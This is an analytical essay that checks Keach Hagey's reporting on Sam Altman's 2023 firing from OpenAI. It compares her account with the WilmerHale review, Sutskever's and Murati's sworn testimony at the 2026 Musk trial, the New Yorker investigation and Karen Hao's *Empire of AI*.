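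At a staff meeting that Friday afternoon, an employee asked Sutskever whether they would ever find out what Altman had done, and he said no. OpenAI's executives then pressed the board for about 40 minutes to give examples, but the directors refused, citing legal reasons. The executives warned them that the US attorney's office in Manhattan was among those asking questions. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the excerpt, describes another meeting, where Murati and her colleagues gave the board 30 minutes to explain itself or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise.

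Murati could tell directors that Altman managed people badly without wanting them to remove him overnight, give no reasons and leave her in charge. That may explain why she led a revolt against a decision based partly on her own complaints.

In *Artificial*, Hagey said that the board's failure to give examples "left a big hole" whether or not it had the evidence, and Altman's supporters filled it. Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, decided within a day that this was "a kooky board" doing kooky things. OpenAI had also been about to let employees sell shares at a valuation of nearly $90 billion, and the firing put the sale on hold. Hagey told TWiT that employees stood to make millions of dollars each and thought their equity would be worthless without Altman. She did not think money was their only motive. Many also found him inspiring and believed they were building one of the most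 important products in the history of technology.

On Sunday 19 November, after a day of talks about bringing Altman back, the board instead hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Fewer than a dozen people came to Shear's first staff meeting. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. Overnight, employees wrote a letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman and resign. Nearly all of the staff signed it, including Murati.

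Sutskever signed too. Brockman's wife, Anna, had cried and pleaded with him in OpenAI's lobby, where he had officiated at the couple's wedding four years earlier. Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Hagey thought the directors could not prevail after this, because he had started the effort to remove Altman and had spoken for them when they fired him.

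The letter showed that the board could not run OpenAI without Altman. Most of the people who signed it had never seen the charges against him, so it was not a verdict on them. The directors still had a legal argument for holding out, because their duty was to the charity's mission. When executives warned that the company might collapse, Toner replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." This reply was defensible for a director of the charity, but it gave employees another reason to want her gone. Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner later told the *Journal* an OpenAI lawyer had warned her she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign. Toner called this an intimidation tactic.

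### The settlement and the WilmerHale review

The two sides reached a deal on the evening of Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither regained his board seat at that point. Sutskever lost his seat, and Toner and McCauley resigned. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, the former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. OpenAI also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board and promised an independent review.

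Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of its conclusions in March 2024:

- A breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to the firing.
- The directors were not acting on worries about the safety of OpenAI's products, how fast it was developing them, its finances, or what it had told investors and customers.
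- The directors' public announcement accurately recounted their reasons.
- They acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.
- They had the authority to fire him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Altman rejoined the board immediately, and OpenAI treated the result as a vindication, but it was a limited one. A board can have good reason to fire a chief executive even when his conduct does not require it, and WilmerHale found that this board had acted within its discretion. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith. The summary also does not cover the individual allegations, such as whether Altman misquoted McCauley or told the board about approvals that the DSB had not given.

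Nobody outside the process can supply the missing detail. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) said that the lawyers had submitted a report, which OpenAI had not published. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found in an investigation for *The New Yorker* that no written report existed. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this. Taylor and Summers, who had both joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, therefore controlled almost everything the public learned about the findings.

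### Was effective altruism to blame?

Hagey opens both the book and the excerpt with Thiel's dinner with Altman. The Decoder quotes Thiel warning Altman that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff". A reader who starts there will expect a story about a movement taking over a company.

Mowshowitz calls the excerpt the best-researched account of the firing but thinks its opening is misleading. He accepts that the conversation took place, but he thinks Thiel was wrong and that the evidence in the rest of the article concerns dishonesty and bad management. He worries that many readers will stop before they reach that evidence. He thinks Thiel's warning matters only because such fears led Altman to mislead the board and try to get rid of Toner. Mowshowitz has a stake in the argument because he shares the safety camp's fears about AI and believes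 that Altman's allies blamed that camp unfairly.

The directors' own statements support him. During the ouster they told staff that the decision was "not about product safety or security". Toner said soon afterwards that they had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work, and WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion. The votes do not fit a simple EA takeover either. The directors needed four votes, and Fortune (2023) linked Toner and McCauley to EA but said it was unclear whether Sutskever belonged to the movement. Some of the directors' most damaging evidence came from Murati, who then campaigned for Altman's return.

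Hagey has sometimes given the effective altruism (EA) movement a larger role in the firing. In the notes to her spring 2025 interview on Keen On America, the host writes that it "involved tensions" between an EA faction focused on safety and Altman's more commercial approach. That wording may be blunter than hers, and it fits poorly with the excerpt, where most of her evidence is about Altman's honesty and management.

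Still, Mowshowitz goes too far when he says the firing had nothing to do with safety. The GPT-4 approvals, the India test and the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo all concerned OpenAI's safety reviews. The directors objected that they could not tell whether the reviews were working if Altman gave them false information, though they did not claim that any of these models was dangerous. A board that cared less about safety might never have asked for the DSB's paperwork, and would probably have been less willing to risk the company over the answer. The dispute over new directors was also partly about safety, since some of the board wanted a safety expert and could not get Altman to agree to one.

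Thiel's warning is better evidence of what Altman's side believed than of why the board acted. According to the *Journal*'s first reconstruction, Altman blamed himself after the firing for letting people too worried about safety take over the board. Two days before the firing, OpenAI's leaders were discussing how to distance the company from EA in a Slack channel that included Sutskever. By then, Sutskever had given the directors his evidence, and they were about to vote.

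## How well has Hagey's account held up against sworn testimony and rival investigations?

Ilya Sutskever gave a deposition in San Francisco on 1 October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, handed him Hagey's article of 28 March as Exhibit 20. Sutskever said he was not familiar with the article, had not spoken to Hagey for it, and did not know who had.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, later read Sutskever two of Hagey's sentences about his state of mind. In the first, Hagey wrote that Sutskever had been waiting for the "board dynamics" to allow Altman to be replaced. Sutskever said this was correct. He had wanted a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but it was not feasible until several directors left in quick succession. In the second, Hagey wrote that Sutskever had expected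 employees to cheer the firing. Sutskever denied this, saying he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

Hagey had therefore correctly reported the private intention of a man who had not talked to her, which suggests that she had a source close to him. That source may have been Murati. At the trial the following spring, Sutskever said he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). But he had also confided in the outside directors, so the source could have been one of them. Second-hand sourcing tends to produce errors like the line about cheering. The error is small, since Sutskever badly misjudged the staff in either version.

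### What the memo rested on

Sutskever confirmed that he sent the outside directors a 52-page memo on Altman, using disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He said he wrote it after he had told the directors his concerns and one of them, most likely Adam D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. So the directors were looking for evidence against Altman before they saw the memo. On its first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. He testified that he thought Altman should be fired.

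Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he felt that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". Hagey had written that Sutskever "was terrified" of Altman finding out who was talking to the board. Sutskever's testimony supports the substance of her account, but "terrified" is stronger than the "generalized concern" he described when Molo asked what worried him about a leak.

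Eddy then went through the memo asking Sutskever how he knew what he had written. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati, and so had much of the rest:

- **GPT-4 Turbo.** Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about the opinion of the company lawyer Jason Kwon, who had supposedly said the model could skip the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). He never asked Kwon. He did not know whether the model had in fact gone through the DSB.
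- **The human resources chief.** He described her presence at Altman's meetings with Murati as "subtle retaliation" for Murati's feedback, but did not speak to her.
- **Y Combinator.** He wrote that the accelerator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, and she was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not check with Lightcap.

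Sutskever said "It didn't occur to me" when asked why he had not spoken to the people he named. He had "fully believed" Murati. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several other employees, but he did not know whether they had. He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". When she asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

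Sutskever's testimony confirms Hagey's description of the memo but makes the memo look weaker. She had reported that many of the allegations relied on screenshots from Murati's Slack account, but her readers could not have known how little Sutskever had done to check the stories behind them. Hagey's reporting on Y Combinator is better than the memo's because she interviewed people who had worked there. Sutskever did have direct knowledge of at least one episode. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run", which matches Hagey's account of the rivalry between Sutskever and Pachocki over research.

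### Toner, McCauley and Anthropic

Hagey's most serious charge is that Altman told Sutskever that Tasha McCauley wanted Helen Toner off the board, when McCauley had not said so. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley testified that Altman had misrepresented her view. She knows what her own view was, but she did not hear what Altman told Sutskever.

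Sutskever was not a neutral listener. He testified that Toner's paper praising Anthropic had struck him as "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed her possible departure with Altman and "at least at one point" supported it. A few weeks later he joined Toner in voting to fire Altman.

Sutskever's answer leaves unclear when he came to support Toner's removal. If Altman's remark about McCauley helped persuade him, a false statement nearly led to a director's removal, and Hagey is right to call it egregious. If Sutskever already agreed with Altman, Altman had less reason to invent an ally, and it is more plausible that one of them misunderstood or misremembered. Hagey's charge still stands, but the story is more complicated than Altman scheming against Toner and Sutskever catching him.

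Sutskever also said that on the weekend after the firing, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other first. The directors held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all.

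The Information had reported an approach to Anthropic within days of the firing, so the talks were not a secret that Hagey had missed. Her explanation of why the board lost concentrates on the directors' silence and the staff revolt. Sutskever's account of the call adds that by that weekend he disagreed with his fellow directors about what should happen to the company. That disagreement may have made it easier for him to change sides on the Monday, though he testified that he signed the letter calling for Altman's return because he wanted to keep OpenAI from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

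He also confirmed that Toner had said OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission, and thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

### The 2026 trial

Musk's case went to trial in a federal court in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. He accused Altman, Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the charity he had helped to found. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm, and he asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used the firing to attack Altman's credibility with the words of his former colleagues.

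Murati's evidence mattered most for Hagey's account, because so much of the board's case had come from her. Jurors watched her recorded deposition on 6 May. She said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also said he had created chaos, set executives against each other and at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

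Murati also repeated the GPT-4 Turbo story under oath. When asked whether Altman was telling the truth when he said the legal department had cleared a model to skip the DSB, she answered "no". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, singles out this exchange as the most striking in her deposition. Murati had spoken to both Altman and Kwon, so her testimony is much better evidence than Sutskever's memo. But Sutskever got the story from her, so both accounts rest on her word, and she might have misunderstood what either man meant.

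Murati wanted Altman to remain chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing because she feared the company would fall apart. Her criticism was "completely management related", according to a report from The Verge reposted by Techyes (2026). This fits Hagey's account, in which Murati gave the board damaging evidence and then campaigned to reverse its decision. Jurors also saw texts from the days of the ouster in which Altman asked Murati whether things were going "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

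Toner's testimony matched what she had told reporters. She said there had been "no one single cause", and described a pattern concerning Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. She said the directors' discussions had started in earnest when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. According to the Daily Journal, she repeated that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and added that she was used to directors not being informed. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026), another account from the trial, reports that a former director who had voted to fire Altman blamed his deceptions for a "toxic culture of lying".

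Trial testimony somewhat strengthened the ChatGPT complaint. Shivon Zilis, who was also on the board when OpenAI launched the chatbot, said board members had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she had reasons to help his case. But her testimony makes it harder to dismiss the complaint as something Toner thought of after the firing.

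Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, supported another part of Hagey's account. She testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the DSB had evaluated it. She did not think that model was very risky, but she wanted OpenAI to follow its safety procedures reliably before it had more powerful models to release. Her testimony confirms the breach, but it does not establish that Altman knew of it when he sat through a long board meeting without mentioning it.

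Sutskever testified in person on 11 May, confirming the memo's accusations and saying Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. Reuters reported that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. His deposition supports the weaker claim that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and assembled the memo when the directors asked for it.

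### Altman's defence and the verdict

Altman took the stand the next day. He rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Molo said this did not answer the question and asked again whether he had misled people in business. "I do not think so," Altman replied, DW reported.

Altman also defended his work at OpenAI, saying that he and his colleagues had built an "extremely large charity" through hard work and that Musk had wanted to control it himself. According to Altman, when the co-founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. Altman said they had started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. This is a reasonable answer to Musk's accusation, but it has little to do with whether Altman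 told his directors the truth in 2023.

Other witnesses helped Altman more on that question. Sutskever admitted relying on second-hand stories, called the firing "rushed" and described the board as inexperienced. Murati, the source of many of those stories, had wanted Altman to stay. Several of Altman's critics also had competing interests. Musk owned a rival AI company, and Murati and Sutskever had both left OpenAI to start their own. Sutskever, however, had little to gain financially from telling a jury that OpenAI's chief executive was a liar, because he still held a stake in the company that he valued at about $7 billion and thought it was probably paying his legal fees.

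In testimony that bears on Hagey's reporting about his investments, Altman confirmed that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His frequent statement that he held no equity in the company was therefore true only of direct ownership.

On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The finding rested on the statute of limitations, so the jury did not have to decide whether Altman was honest. Even a verdict on the merits would have depended on what the founders had promised Musk and whether they had broken a charitable trust. No court has ruled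 on whether the board was right to fire Altman.

The testimony still allows a check on Hagey's main claims about the ouster.

| Hagey's claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever was waiting for a board less friendly to Altman | Confirmed | Sutskever agreed under oath |
| The directors received a dossier in expiring emails | Confirmed | Sutskever, who added that they had asked for it |
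| The screenshots came largely from Murati | Confirmed | Sutskever said "most or all" |
| The board was not told in advance about ChatGPT | Confirmed | Toner and Zilis |
| Microsoft used GPT-4 in India without DSB approval | Confirmed | Campbell, though not on what Altman knew |
| Sutskever expected staff to cheer | Corrected | He expected no strong reaction |
| Altman misreported legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo | Rests on one person | Murati, now under oath |
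| Altman used the head of human resources to keep Murati in check | Rests on one person | Murati; Sutskever did not ask the HR chief |
| Altman misquoted McCauley to Sutskever | Rests on one person | McCauley denies the view; only Sutskever reports hearing Altman attribute it to her |

Hagey was right about nearly everything the witnesses could confirm, including who gave the board its evidence and how. The unsettled claims mostly concern what Altman said in private, and they matter most to the charge that he lied.

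### The New Yorker's documents

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published their 16,000-word investigation in *The New Yorker* in April 2026, three weeks before the trial. They drew on more than 100 interviews, fewer than Hagey conducted for her book, but they also had confidential documents. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* describes about seventy pages of Slack messages and human resources files that Sutskever had compiled for the board. Sutskever's memo on Altman was 52 pages long, and he testified that he had written a similar one about Brockman, which may explain Techzine's higher page count.

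Farrow and Marantz also had notes by Dario Amodei, who concluded that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz's description of the collected material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some directors had taken the material as proof that Altman could not be trusted with a role that put the future of humanity in his hands.

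Farrow and Marantz's investigation agrees with Hagey's account, but much of that agreement arises because both draw heavily on Sutskever's files, and Murati had supplied most of what was in them. Seeing the files allowed Farrow and Marantz to quote accurately what the directors had read, but not to establish that it was true. Amodei's notes are more useful as corroboration because he left OpenAI in 2020, almost three years before Sutskever wrote his memo. He was not a disinterested witness either, since he had fought with Altman over how to run the company and by 2026 led its strongest competitor. Sutskever thought that some of Amodei's demands at OpenAI had been unfair, and his memo faulted Altman only for not giving Amodei a clear answer to them.

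The podcast interview *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) goes well beyond the ouster, covering possible fraud, OpenAI's work on safety, and the national security risks of Altman's dealings in the Gulf. In her 2024 report on Altman's search for chip money, Hagey had treated some of those dealings mainly as evidence of his ambition, whereas Farrow and Marantz asked whether they were dangerous.

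### Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*

Karen Hao, a former *Journal* reporter, had far less access to Altman than Hagey. She spent three days at OpenAI's offices in 2019 for a profile in *MIT Technology Review*, and the company disliked the result enough to stop talking to her for years. For *Empire of AI* she relied on current and former employees and internal documents. She also reported from Kenya, where workers earned a few dollars an hour or less sorting disturbing text for OpenAI, and from Chile, where residents were fighting a planned data centre over its water use.

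Hao argues that AI companies resemble colonial empires because they take other people's data, labour and natural resources, and justify this by promising to benefit humanity. Altman's character matters less to this argument than to Hagey's, because a more honest chief executive could run the same kind of company. Hagey wrote a biography, so she gives much more space to Altman's family, mentors and early career. Her book is more useful for understanding why people keep backing him, while Hao's better explains how OpenAI's growth harms people who have no contact with him.

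Hagey and Hao agree on the basic sequence of events in the ouster, but Hao puts more weight on fears about AGI. She reports that Sutskever did not think Altman should have his finger on the button for AGI, and that Murati was uncomfortable with Altman leading OpenAI towards it. Fortune (2025) repeated both remarks in its coverage of the OpenAI Files, a dossier that two watchdog groups compiled.

Trial testimony supports Hao's version better for Sutskever than for Murati. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was bad for the creation of safe AGI. Murati described her criticism as being about management and said she had wanted Altman to stay, which is closer to Hagey's account. Both of Hao's quotations could still be accurate. Murati may have had doubts about Altman and AGI in the autumn of 2023 but thought firing him without warning would be worse.

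Hagey and Hao disagree more sharply about how far to trust Altman's explanations. Altman denied knowing about the equity provision in OpenAI's exit agreements. Hao concluded that he was lying, whereas Hagey reports the denial with little further comment. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox published company papers that gave OpenAI power over employees' equity and carried Altman's signature. Hagey's restraint is defensible, because Altman may have approved the papers without reading them closely, though a chief executive should read the terms before signing away his employees' equity.
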